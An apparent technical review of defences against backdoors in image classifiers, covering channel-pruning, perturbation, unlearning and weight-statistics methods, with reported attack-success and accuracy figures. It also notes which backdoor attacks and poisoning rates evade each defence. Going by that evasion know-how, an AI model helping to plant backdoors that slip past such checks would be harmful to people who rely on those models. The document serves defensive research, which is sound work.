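In *CL-Guard* (2026), Xiao, Huang and colleagues first identify the channels that are critical to normal predictions and treat the rest as suspect. Using clean images, they trace each prediction backwards through the network to estimate how much each channel contributed. For each image, they give the top quarter of a layer's channels a grade of 2, the next quarter a grade of 1 and the rest 0. They combine these grades first within each class and then across classes.

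About 30% of channels typically get the top grade, which is too few to preserve accuracy. CL-Guard therefore adds random channels from the middle grade until the critical set contains 60% of all channels. It repeats this random selection several times and keeps the set that gives the highest accuracy on clean images.

CL-Guard switches off the other 40% of channels only temporarily, while it trains the critical channels on clean images. It then trains two linked networks, one restricted to a selected set of weights and the other using all of them. The two share a feature extractor but have separate final classifiers, and each learns partly from the other's outputs. The selected set changes during training, so weights that were initially excluded can return.

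Xiao and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on Tiny ImageNet, and gave each defence 10% of the clean training data. The table gives average attack success and clean accuracy after three of the defences. FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, fine-tunes the network without selecting channels to remove.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: attack success | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy |
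|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 23.2% | 92.8% | 37.8% | 52.6% |
| FT-SAM | 8.0% | 92.8% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| CL-Guard | 2.6% | 92.5% | 2.1% | 52.5% |

CL-Guard was the most effective of the three on both datasets, though it lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by nearly five points. To test the choice of channels, Xiao and colleagues replaced the critical set with a random one and kept the rest of the method. Attack success was higher and clean accuracy lower, so the choice mattered. But FT-SAM's result on CIFAR-10 shows that training can remove most of a backdoor without selecting channels, so CL-Guard's success is only weak evidence about where the backdoors were.

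CL-Guard also assumes that trigger channels contribute little to predictions on clean images. Xiao and colleagues recognise that a trigger channel may rank highly for the target class, and they intend the comparison across classes to correct for this. But when two grades differ, they keep the higher one. A channel that matters only for recognising airplanes would therefore stay in the critical set, even if the trigger also acted through it to produce the label "airplane".

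## Exposing trigger channels by perturbing or unlearning

Besides ranking a backdoored network's channels by their activity on clean images, a defender can change the network and observe how it fails. If some channels link the trigger to the target class, a small change to the network might activate them without the trigger, and the network would then assign clean images to the target class.

### Imitating the trigger with small changes

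Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturbed the channels of three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had no backdoor, one had a BadNets backdoor and one had an input-aware backdoor. They multiplied each channel's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with a separate δ and ξ for each channel. They searched between −ε and ε for the values of δ and ξ that most increased the loss on clean images.

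At any given ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. Most of their errors were predictions of the target class, although no image contained the trigger. The clean network showed no such bias.

Wu and Wang explain this by assuming that trigger channels are dormant on clean images. Suppose a channel's weighted input from a clean image is 3 and its bias is −2.8, so its output is 0.2. With ε = 0.4, the most harmful change might multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The output is then 4.2 − 1.68 = 2.52, more than twelve times as large. If later layers raise the target class's score when this channel is active, they now receive much the same signal from the clean image as from a triggered one.

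A completely silent channel is harder to find this way because its gradient is zero, as in fine-tuning. But the search starts from random values of δ and ξ, which may activate the channel enough to give it a gradient.

Class imbalance does not explain the preference for the target class. BadNets relabels images from other classes, so the target class had 7,250 training images and each of the others had 4,750. Wu and Wang trained a clean network on a dataset with the same imbalance, replacing the mislabelled images with extra genuine images of the target class. Under perturbation, its error rate was almost the same as that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted the target class much less often than the BadNets network did. They also tested SIG, a clean-label attack that leaves the classes balanced. That network was more fragile than the clean ones too, and most of its errors were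 predictions of the target class.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to choose which channels to remove. It gives each channel a mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of { α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is the average loss on the defender's clean images. The vectors m, δ and ξ each have one entry per channel, and ⊙ multiplies all of a channel's parameters by that channel's entry. The entries of δ and ξ stay between −ε and ε. The first term is the loss of the masked network, and the second is its loss under the worst perturbation. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

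In the example above, the worst-case output with mask value m is 3(m + 0.4) − 1.68. It reaches zero when m falls to 0.16, so lowering the mask that far stops the perturbation from activating the channel. This has little effect on clean images if they barely activate the channel. For a channel that recognises wings, lowering the mask would increase the first term of the objective, so the mask should stay high.

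ANP alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, it draws random values of δ and ξ, moves each one by ε in the direction that increases the loss, and clips the results to the allowed range. It then holds them fixed and updates the mask:

m ← clip( m − η · ∇ₘ[ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ], 0, 1 )

Here ∇ₘ is the gradient with respect to the mask values, η is the step size, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Wu and Wang started with every mask value at 1 and ran 2,000 updates with ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 and η = 0.2. They then set to zero the weights of every channel whose mask value was below 0.2 and left the other weights unchanged. They kept the biases because removing them could do further damage.

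Batch normalisation can cancel a change to a channel's weights and bias, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift instead.

### Results with 500 clean images

Wu and Wang gave ANP 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
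|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Blend | 94.8% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 93.8% | 92.7% | 99.9% | 4.0% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

ANP is a cleaner lesion test than Fine-Pruning because it doesn't fine-tune the network. With only 50 clean images, attack success stayed below 6%, but clean accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%. ANP needs little data partly because it learns only one number per channel, for a total of 4,810 in ResNet-18.

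To check whether the perturbations mattered, Wu and Wang also learned a mask without them by setting α to 1. None of that mask's values came close to zero. When they removed channels in order of mask value, removing about 5% eliminated the BadNets backdoor with either mask, but with the mask learned without perturbations, clean accuracy also started to fall sharply at that point. The perturbations therefore helped to separate trigger channels from channels needed for normal classification.

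Stronger perturbations can undo this separation. With ε = 0.4, using ten search steps instead of one increased the number of channels pruned from a Blend network from 233 to 296, but also raised attack success after pruning from 0.5% to 31.3%. Wu and Wang suggest that a strong perturbation makes many normal channels sensitive too, so sensitivity no longer distinguishes the channels that matter to the backdoor. With ε = 0.1, the extra steps helped, reducing attack success from 65.2% to 0.9%. Sensitivity therefore identifies trigger channels only when the perturbation has a suitable strength.

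The most concentrated backdoor was in a small network for handwritten digits, with 48 convolutional channels and 512 units in a fully connected layer. Removing two channels from the second convolutional layer cut attack success from 99.99% to 0.43% and clean accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%. When ANP could prune only the fully connected layer, it removed 150 units, left attack success at 4.4% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.5%. This fits the view that the trigger uses separate channels in early layers but shares units with normal classification in later ones.

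### Unlearning with weights, relearning with a mask

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, disturbs the network much more. It has three steps:

1. **Unlearning.** Change all the weights to increase the loss on clean images, and stop when accuracy on them is no better than chance. Call the resulting weights θ̂.
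2. **Relearning.** Keep θ̂ fixed and give each filter a mask value that starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. On the same clean images, solve min over m of L(m ⊙ θ̂).
3. **Pruning.** Return to the original network and remove the filters whose mask values have fallen below a threshold.

Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 worked best. In practice, Li and colleagues let clean accuracy fall by about two points, a drop that a defender can measure without the trigger.

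Li and colleagues expected unlearning on clean images to damage mainly the channels used for normal classification and leave trigger channels largely intact. If relearning could also change every weight, it could reverse the damage without revealing anything about the trigger. Relearning instead adjusts a mask with only one number per filter, so it can't restore the individual weights. They argue that the network must therefore reuse its trigger channels to make up for the lost features, and that this lowers those channels' mask values.

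The last part of this argument is hard to follow, because a mask that starts at 1 can only weaken a channel. A simpler explanation is that the mask restores correct labels by removing evidence for the attacker's label, without repairing the damaged features of other classes. Li and colleagues found that the unlearned network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label, and in tests of ten attacks this label identified the target class every time. A CIFAR-10 network that labels everything "airplane" has an accuracy of exactly 10%, which is where unlearning stops. Suppose such a network scores a dog image 5 for "airplane" and 2 for "dog", and one channel contributes 4 points of the airplane score. Turning that channel off lowers the airplane score to 1, so the network labels the image "dog" again.

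Both stages were necessary. When Li and colleagues learned a mask without unlearning first, the BadNets backdoor still succeeded on every triggered image. When they pruned straight after unlearning, attack success fell to 0%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 40.5%. They also compared the four ways of combining weight changes and masks in the two stages, and only unlearning with weights and relearning with a mask reliably removed the backdoor.

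### RNP on twelve attacks

The next table gives RNP's results on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, again with 500 clean images.

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 0.2% | 93.4% | 92.2% | 41 |
| Trojan | 99.9% | 2.2% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 48 |
| Blend | 100.0% | 0.3% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 28 |
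| Clean-label | 100.0% | 8.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 103 |
| SIG | 90.9% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 73 |
| Input-aware | 100.0% | 15.2% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 59 |
| WaNet | 99.1% | 11.0% | 93.7% | 92.8% | 92 |
| Feature collision | 100.0% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 90.9% | 155 |
| DFST | 100.0% | 4.6% | 94.5% | 92.8% | 83 |
| AWP | 94.4% | 1.0% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 40 |
| LIRA | 100.0% | 13.5% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 112 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 71.9% | 1.1% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 78 |

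RNP removed between 28 and 155 channels, at most about 3% of the network. On average, attack success fell from 96.3% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few channels are responsible for a backdoor, and that complex attacks tend to use more of them.

Removing channels did not weaken the BadNets backdoor steadily. Attack success was still 81% with 23 channels removed but only 0.2% with 41 removed. This suggests the backdoor was encoded redundantly. As with Fine-Pruning, the number of channels removed doesn't measure the backdoor's size.

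Li and colleagues also applied the mask to one part of the ResNet-18 at a time. Masking only the first of its four blocks reduced attack success to 10.0% and clean accuracy to 73.4%. Masking only the last block reduced attack success to 6.5% and raised clean accuracy slightly, to 93.6%. In this network, unlike in Wu and Wang's digit network, the backdoor was easier to remove from later layers without damaging normal classification.

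More clean data could make RNP worse. When the defender had 10% of the training set instead of 1%, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% in some cases, especially for the input-aware and clean-label attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that these triggers cover the whole image, so RNP may fail to distinguish them from normal features.

### What unlearning does to trigger channels

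RNP's premise that unlearning leaves trigger channels largely intact has not held up well. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, unlearned clean images in one copy of a backdoored network and triggered images in another. For each channel, they added up the absolute changes in its weights:

weight change of channel k = Σᵢ | θ̂ₖᵢ − θₖᵢ |

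where θₖᵢ is the channel's i-th weight before unlearning and θ̂ₖᵢ is the same weight afterwards. In the last convolutional layer, the two sets of changes were strongly correlated under all four attacks they examined. The channels that changed most when the network unlearned clean images also changed most when it unlearned the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues explain this through activations. Unlearning triggered images lowers the channels' responses to the trigger, which weakens the backdoor. Unlearning clean images raises the same responses, which then outweigh the evidence for the correct class. Responses to clean images change only slightly in either case. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also treats the neurons that change most during clean unlearning as suspicious, and argues that they become more responsive to the trigger. All this fits the simpler explanation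 of RNP, in which the mask turns down channels that unlearning has strengthened.

The correlation alone can't identify trigger channels, because some channels may change a lot in any kind of training. The channels that change most also seem to help with normal classification. Lin and colleagues set these channels' weights to zero until attack success was at most 0.05%, which left a BadNets network with 69.5% clean accuracy. When they zeroed only the most-changed weights within the selected channels, they reached the same attack success with 80.9% accuracy. This is consistent with Li, Jiang and Yi's suggestion that different weights in a shared filter can serve different tasks.

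### Using channel noise to detect a backdoor

Sensitivity to perturbation can also show whether a network has a backdoor at all. BAN, a detector that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *BAN*, starts with the same search for harmful changes as ANP. The results varied a lot between random starts, so Xu and colleagues added a second step that tries to divide the last features before the classifier into normal and backdoor features. They learn a mask m by solving

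min over m of { L(h(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(h(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) + λ · |m| }

Here g(x) contains the features of a clean image x, y is its correct label, h is the final classification layer, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term keeps features that support the correct label, and the second pushes misleading features into the remainder, 1 − m. Without the penalty λ · |m|, the mask could keep every feature.

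BAN then perturbs the channels and classifies clean images using only the remainder. If most of the predictions fall in one class, it reports a backdoor with that class as the target. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on three architectures, using 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored networks per attack, across five attacks, for each architecture. BAN classified 97.2% of the networks correctly and raised no false alarms on the 60 clean ones.

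They also found that BadNets features are less prominent than those of several newer attacks. The table shows the mask's total in a ResNet-18, out of a possible 8,192, and the loss when the classifier used only the remaining features.

| Attack | Mask total | Loss on remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,259 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 2,085 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,401 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 7,899 | 2.25 |
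| BppAttack | 7,148 | 2.80 |

In the BadNets network, most of the features fell into the remainder, yet those features classified clean images well, so the mask had not isolated a distinct group of backdoor features. This may explain why some detectors that look for such a group do better on complicated triggers than on a simple patch. It also agrees with the TAC values of Tajalli and colleagues, who found a stronger response to WaNet than to BadNets on CIFAR-10.

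The high losses for the newer attacks are harder to interpret. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, and a classifier that receives almost no features may have a similar loss. The remainders for WaNet and the input-aware attack were small, so their losses of 2.34 and 2.25 aren't evidence that the features in them favour the target class. Xu and colleagues make the same point about a BadNets mask learned without the penalty. Only BppAttack's loss is clearly above 2.30, which means its remaining features are misleading.

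Prominence also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons. For the BadNets network in the table, 5% of the data was poisoned. In a separate series of BadNets networks, the loss on the remaining features rose from 0.35 at 5% poisoning to 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. The finding therefore applies to lightly poisoned BadNets networks, not to patch triggers in general.

### Random noise without a search

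ANP and BAN search for the most harmful changes. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, found that random noise can have a similar effect if it is added to the activations. They left the image and weights unchanged and added Gaussian noise after every activation function:

noisy activation = φ(z) + σξ

where z is the input to the activation function φ, ξ is a vector of random numbers with variance 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They usually ran each image through the network 1,000 times and recorded the predicted classes.

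When the noise level σ is large enough, the image no longer affects the predicted label. Ren and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's class scores are the sum of a part that grows in proportion to σ and a part that depends on the image but stays bounded. As σ grows, the first part determines the label. That part depends on the weights and the noise, so the distribution of labels is a property of the network.

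The proof doesn't establish which labels the network will predict most often. In clean networks, predictions were spread over many classes, while in backdoored networks nearly all of them fell in the target class. This held for five attacks and three combinations of architecture and dataset. Random noise in the images or the weights did not make predictions concentrate on the target class.

Grond's backdoor seemed to survive weight noise, and the result for weights makes it somewhat less likely that this was only because the noisy network favoured the target class even without the trigger. However, Ren and colleagues did not test Grond.

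Ren and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network uses a large share of its internal representation for the target class. The proof allows for another possible reason. Biases stay fixed while the noise grows, so in the limit the biases no longer matter. A channel that a negative bias keeps inactive on clean images would then often become active, as in Wu and Wang's explanation. Ren and colleagues did not test this. Their main experiment also can't locate the backdoor, because the noise affects every channel. When they added noise to one layer at a time, predictions still concentrated on the target class for every layer they chose.

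The effect was weaker in shallow convolutional networks. In DeiT, an image transformer, predictions first concentrated on the target class, then partly spread out again as the noise increased.

### What would count against each method

According to *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), pruning defences share the premise that specific subsets of a network's convolutional components are responsible for backdoor behaviour. ANP and RNP rely on this premise, but BAN and APEX rely on somewhat different ones.

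| Method | Assumption about specialisation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Trigger channels are more sensitive to small changes than channels that normal classification needs | The most sensitive channels matter little to the backdoor, or matter just as much to clean images |
| RNP | The channels that the mask turns down after unlearning serve mainly the backdoor in the original network | Those channels also support normal classification |
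| BAN | One fixed mask can divide the last features into normal and backdoor features | Both tasks need the same features, or the backdoor uses different features in different images |
| APEX | The network as a whole is biased towards the target class | A backdoored network spreads its predictions under noise, or a clean one concentrates them |

Some evidence already contradicts ANP's assumption. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied ANP to networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor, and clean accuracy still fell by about 2.5 points. Some sensitive channels therefore belong to normal classification. In the twelve-attack comparison, ANP also left the feature-collision attack with a success rate of 74.8%, perhaps because the attack's features overlap with normal ones. A surviving backdoor is weaker evidence than lost accuracy, because ANP's search may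 have missed the right channels. For example, ANP left the Blend attack with a success rate of 97.2% in tests by Xu and colleagues, but 0.5% in Wu and Wang's experiments.

RNP works least well at low poisoning rates. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the images instead of 10%, pruning reduced attack success to 5.3% but left clean accuracy at 84.8%. At 0.5%, it eliminated the backdoor but left clean accuracy at only 56.3%. Li and colleagues think the backdoor is hidden among normal channels in lightly poisoned networks. Using RNP to remove a BadNets backdoor from EfficientNet, a compact architecture, also reduced accuracy, from 76.7% to 65.6%. Either the two tasks share more channels in these networks, or the mask identifies the trigger channels less accurately.

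Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask doesn't always match the division between normal and backdoor features. But they can remove backdoors without pruning, by training the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the harmful noise. This cut the average success rate of five attacks from 99.3% to 2.2%, so a defence can exploit the network's sensitivity to the noise without knowing which channels are responsible.

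Sensitivity doesn't require dedicated channels either. Amplifying a shared channel whose high values indicate the trigger would push clean images towards the target class, but removing it would harm both tasks. A stricter test of ANP and RNP would restore the pruned channels, then remove them one at a time and in small groups, measuring the change in both clean loss and backdoor loss. If clean loss rose about as much as backdoor loss, that would suggest the backdoor shares those channels with normal classification.

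## Finding trigger channels from weights and activation statistics

ANP and RNP disturb a network to find the channels that matter to the backdoor. Other methods examine numbers fixed by training, such as a channel's weights or its average activity recorded during training. These methods are fast, and one of them needs no images. But each relies on the backdoor leaving some trace in these numbers, which it might not do.

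### How much a channel can amplify a change

A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, yet it outweighs the evidence from the rest of the picture. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that some channels must therefore be very sensitive to small changes in the image. Their defence, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), looks for such channels in the weights. It uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For channel k, this is the smallest number L such that

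‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′. TAC measures how far the trigger moves the channel's output, so it cannot exceed L times the average size of the change that the trigger makes to the image. A low constant therefore guarantees a low TAC, but a high constant only allows a high one.

The exact constant is hard to calculate, so CLP uses an upper bound. For a channel in layer l,

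L ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

Here w_k contains the channel's own weights, and σ(W_i) is the spectral norm of layer i, the most the layer can stretch any vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it adds no factor to the product. The factors for the earlier layers are the same for every channel in layer l, so CLP compares the channels in a layer by their own weights alone. The score therefore doesn't depend on what a channel responds to. A channel fed by a trigger detector and one fed by a wheel detector get the same score if their weights are equally large.

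For a convolutional filter, CLP arranges the weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and takes the spectral norm of that matrix. This norm is quick to compute but not a strict bound. A 3-by-3 filter whose nine weights all equal 1 turns a uniform area of 1s into 9s, while the norm of its matrix is 3.

Batch normalisation also affects the score. After training, it multiplies a channel's output by a fixed number, scale / s, where s is the stored standard deviation, and then adds a constant. The constant shifts the output equally for every image, so it has no effect on sensitivity. The score is therefore

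score of channel k = (|scale| / s) · σ(w_k)

CLP removes every channel whose score is more than u standard deviations above the mean score of its layer.

Suppose a layer has 50 channels. In 49 of them, the filter norm is 0.5, the scale is 1 and s is 0.5, so the score is 1.0. The last channel has a filter norm of 0.6, a scale of 1.5 and an s of 0.3, so its score is 3.0. Its filter norm is only slightly larger than the others, so most of the difference comes from batch normalisation. The layer's mean score is 1.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The cutoff is 1.88 with u = 3 and 2.44 with u = 5, so CLP removes the last channel in either case.

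If five of the 50 channels score 3.0, the mean rises to 1.2 and the standard deviation to 0.6. The cutoff for u = 3 is then exactly 3.0, so CLP removes nothing. In any set of numbers, fewer than 10% can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than 4% can be more than five above it. The rule can therefore work only if the trigger channels are a small minority of their layer.

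### How well CLP works

With u = 3, CLP nearly eliminated seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues used u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, where CLP reduced average attack success from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. ANP left attack success at 17.6% and Fine-Pruning at 47.2%, although both used 1,000 clean images. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The best u depended on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, which did not work for the other networks, though values between 3 and 4 gave good results overall. A defender without images cannot measure clean accuracy after pruning, so they have no way to notice a bad choice of u.

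Later tests of CLP on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave very different results from the original experiment for the same attacks. For BadNets, Zheng and colleagues originally measured an attack success rate of 1.4% after applying CLP, but Iwahana and colleagues measured 33.1% and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports 49.0%. The results for WaNet varied even more. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.6% attack success and 94.1% clean accuracy, while Iwahana and colleagues measured 100% and 10.2%, about what a network would score if it gave every image the target label. Across six attacks, Iwahana and colleagues found average attack success rates of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on German traffic signs. The size of a network's weights depends on how it was trained, so differences in training may explain some of this variation.

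CLP measures how strongly a channel could respond to some change in the image, not whether the channel is specialised. A channel could respond strongly because it detects a trigger or because it detects a faint but useful feature. The evidence connecting the score to TAC comes from a single ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. A backdoor could also work without unusually large weights by combining small responses from many channels, and some newer attacks remain almost as effective after CLP.

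### Two groups of activations in one channel

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng and colleagues studied activations instead of weights. They recorded the highest value in each channel's feature map before ReLU, because ReLU hides differences between negative values. In most channels of a backdoored network, these values followed roughly the same bell curve for clean and triggered images. In a typical trigger channel, the values for clean and triggered images formed two separate groups.

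They therefore assumed that a channel's values over the poisoned training set follow a mixture of two Gaussian distributions:

(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where ρ is the poisoned share of the data, μ and σ² are the mean and variance for clean images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are those for triggered images. In ordinary channels the two distributions almost coincide, while in trigger channels their means are far apart. They also assumed that the network has some channels whose removal weakens the backdoor, without which no pruning method could work.

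Entropy-based pruning looks for this mixture directly. The differential entropy of a variable Z with density p is

h(Z) = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

Differential entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The method rescales each channel's values to a variance of 1, which makes the maximum entropy about 1.42. An ordinary channel should have an entropy close to this maximum, and a trigger channel should have a lower one. The method removes channels whose entropy is unusually low for their layer, using an outlier rule like CLP's.

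This requires access to the poisoned training set, but the defender does not need to know which images are poisoned. It suits someone who has collected images from an untrusted source and trained the network themselves.

The other method, which prunes by batch-normalisation statistics, needs only the finished network and a few clean images. The running mean and variance that batch normalisation stored for each channel during training reflect the poisoned images as well as the clean ones. If the trigger strongly affects a channel, the stored values will differ from those the defender measures on clean images. The method expresses the difference as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution describes data from another:

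D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(z) ln [p(z) / q(z)] dz

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If both are Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and stored values μ̃ and σ̃, it becomes

D = ln(σ̃/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ̃)²] / (2σ̃²) − ½

The method removes channels with an unusually high divergence for their layer.

In an invented example, a channel's values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The table shows what each method would calculate.

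| Poisoned share | Mean of all data | Variance of all data | Entropy after rescaling | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1.36 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 4.24 | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The trigger moves this channel by the same amount at both poisoning rates, but both signals are much weaker at 1%, especially the KL divergence. The signals therefore depend on how many poisoned images the training set contained, not only on how the network behaves. A small trigger may weaken the KL divergence further, because batch normalisation averages over every position in the feature map, while the entropy method uses only the highest value.

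### Results of the two methods

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The batch-normalisation method used 500 clean images. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Entropy | Batch-normalisation statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
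| Clean-label | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| WaNet | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Reflection | 98.4% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Input-aware | 97.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.8% with the entropy method and to 93.9% with the batch-normalisation method. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods reduced attack success to below 2% for every attack except Reflection, which still succeeded 17.1% of the time with the entropy method and 23.8% with the batch-normalisation method.

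The batch-normalisation method could remove the BadNets, clean-label and Blend backdoors with only ten clean images. Reflection, which makes an image look as if it contains a reflection of another scene, needed more images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Reflection's clean and triggered activations are closer together. Reflection was also among the hardest backdoors to remove in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

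Entropy comes closer than CLP to measuring specialisation, because a channel with two groups of values distinguishes between two kinds of image. But the two kinds may not be clean and triggered. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a channel that responds only to dogs would have high values for about 10% of the images, and its entropy could be as low as that of a trigger channel at a 10% poisoning rate. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the method removed few important channels of this kind, perhaps because pictures of dogs vary too much to form a separate group.

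The batch-normalisation method avoids this problem for most classes, because dogs raise a dog channel's average in both the training data and the clean images. The exception is the target class, airplane. If triggered images also activate an airplane channel, that channel is active about twice as often on the poisoned training data as on the clean images. The method might then remove the channel, even though it also helps recognise real airplanes.

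The mismatch in the stored statistics is also a side effect, and a backdoor can work without it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoored network for another 100 epochs on clean images alone, its attack success rate stayed at 100%. By then its running averages should have reflected clean images, leaving little for the method to detect.

### More weight than clean images require

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li and colleagues compare the size of a filter's weights (its norm) with the filter's importance for classifying clean images. Most networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that shrinks those the network doesn't need, so a filter's norm should increase with its importance. If the backdoor also uses the filter, the filter's weights are larger than clean images require.

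Suppose a filter has two weights, 3 for a wheel and 4 for the trigger. Its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but its change in clean loss would match that of a filter with a norm of 3. This reasoning applies to shared filters as well as trigger filters, so it doesn't require the two tasks to be completely separate.

To detect a backdoored network, Li and colleagues rank its filters by norm and by clean loss change, then compare the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

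ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of filters and d is the difference between a filter's two ranks. This ρ is unrelated to the poisoned share above. If five filters are in the same order in both rankings, ρ is 1. If the filter with the largest norm instead has the smallest clean loss change, and the other four keep their order, ρ falls to 0.

A defender doesn't know what the correlation would have been without a backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore measure it twice, before and after training the network to do worse on clean images while also shrinking its weights. They expect this step to shrink the weights for normal classification at similar rates, which would preserve the correlation in a clean network and weaken it in a backdoored one. They report a backdoor if

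ρ after / ρ before ≤ 0.2

To estimate how much removing a filter would change the loss on clean data, they multiply each of the filter's weights by its gradient and add up the products. This is faster than removing every filter in turn. They also rescale the norms and the estimates within each layer.

The test detected 98.0% of backdoored networks on average across six attacks, compared with 89.8% for activation clustering. The test's lowest rate was 92.5%, for the input-aware attack. Li and colleagues do not report how often it wrongly flags clean networks.

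A few trigger filters are unlikely to cause the fall in correlation by themselves. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 filters. If their two rankings agreed perfectly and 30 filters then moved from the top of one ranking to the bottom, the correlation would fall only from 1 to 0.96. For it to fall by four-fifths, either the correlation must have been weak to begin with or the rankings must have changed across much of the network. The test may therefore detect backdoored networks well without showing that their backdoors are concentrated in a few filters.

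### Removing filters by magnitude

To remove a backdoor, Li and colleagues give each filter a mask value between 0 and 1 and solve

min over m of { L(m ⊙ θ) + λ · Σₖ mₖ‖θₖ‖ }

where L is the loss on clean images, θₖ contains the weights of filter k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping a filter with a norm of 5 costs five times as much as keeping one with a norm of 1, so a large filter keeps a high mask value only if clean images need it.

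This was enough for BadNets and WaNet but not for DFST or LIRA, whose trigger filters may have smaller weights and so resemble redundant filters. The full method therefore applies the training step from the detection test, which shrinks the weights for normal classification and makes the trigger filters stand out. Separately, it learns mask values between 1 and 2 on the original network, and these values rise for filters that are needed for clean images. It then adds the two mask values for each filter and removes the 30 filters with the lowest totals.

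With 500 clean images, this reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 4.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.2%. On 12 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, it reduced average attack success from 96.7% to 4.5%. DFST and LIRA were the most resistant attacks on CIFAR-10, with remaining success rates of 20.4% and 9.7%. In the same comparison, CLP left both at about 60%, which fits the observation that their trigger filters are harder to spot from the weights.

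The method was also less effective against lightly poisoned networks. With 250 poisoned images, it reduced the success of a BadNets attack from 99.1% to 10.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%. For an all-to-all attack with the same number of poisoned images, the success rate fell only from 63.5% to 44.4%. Li and colleagues think that backdoor weights blend in with clean ones when there are few poisoned images.

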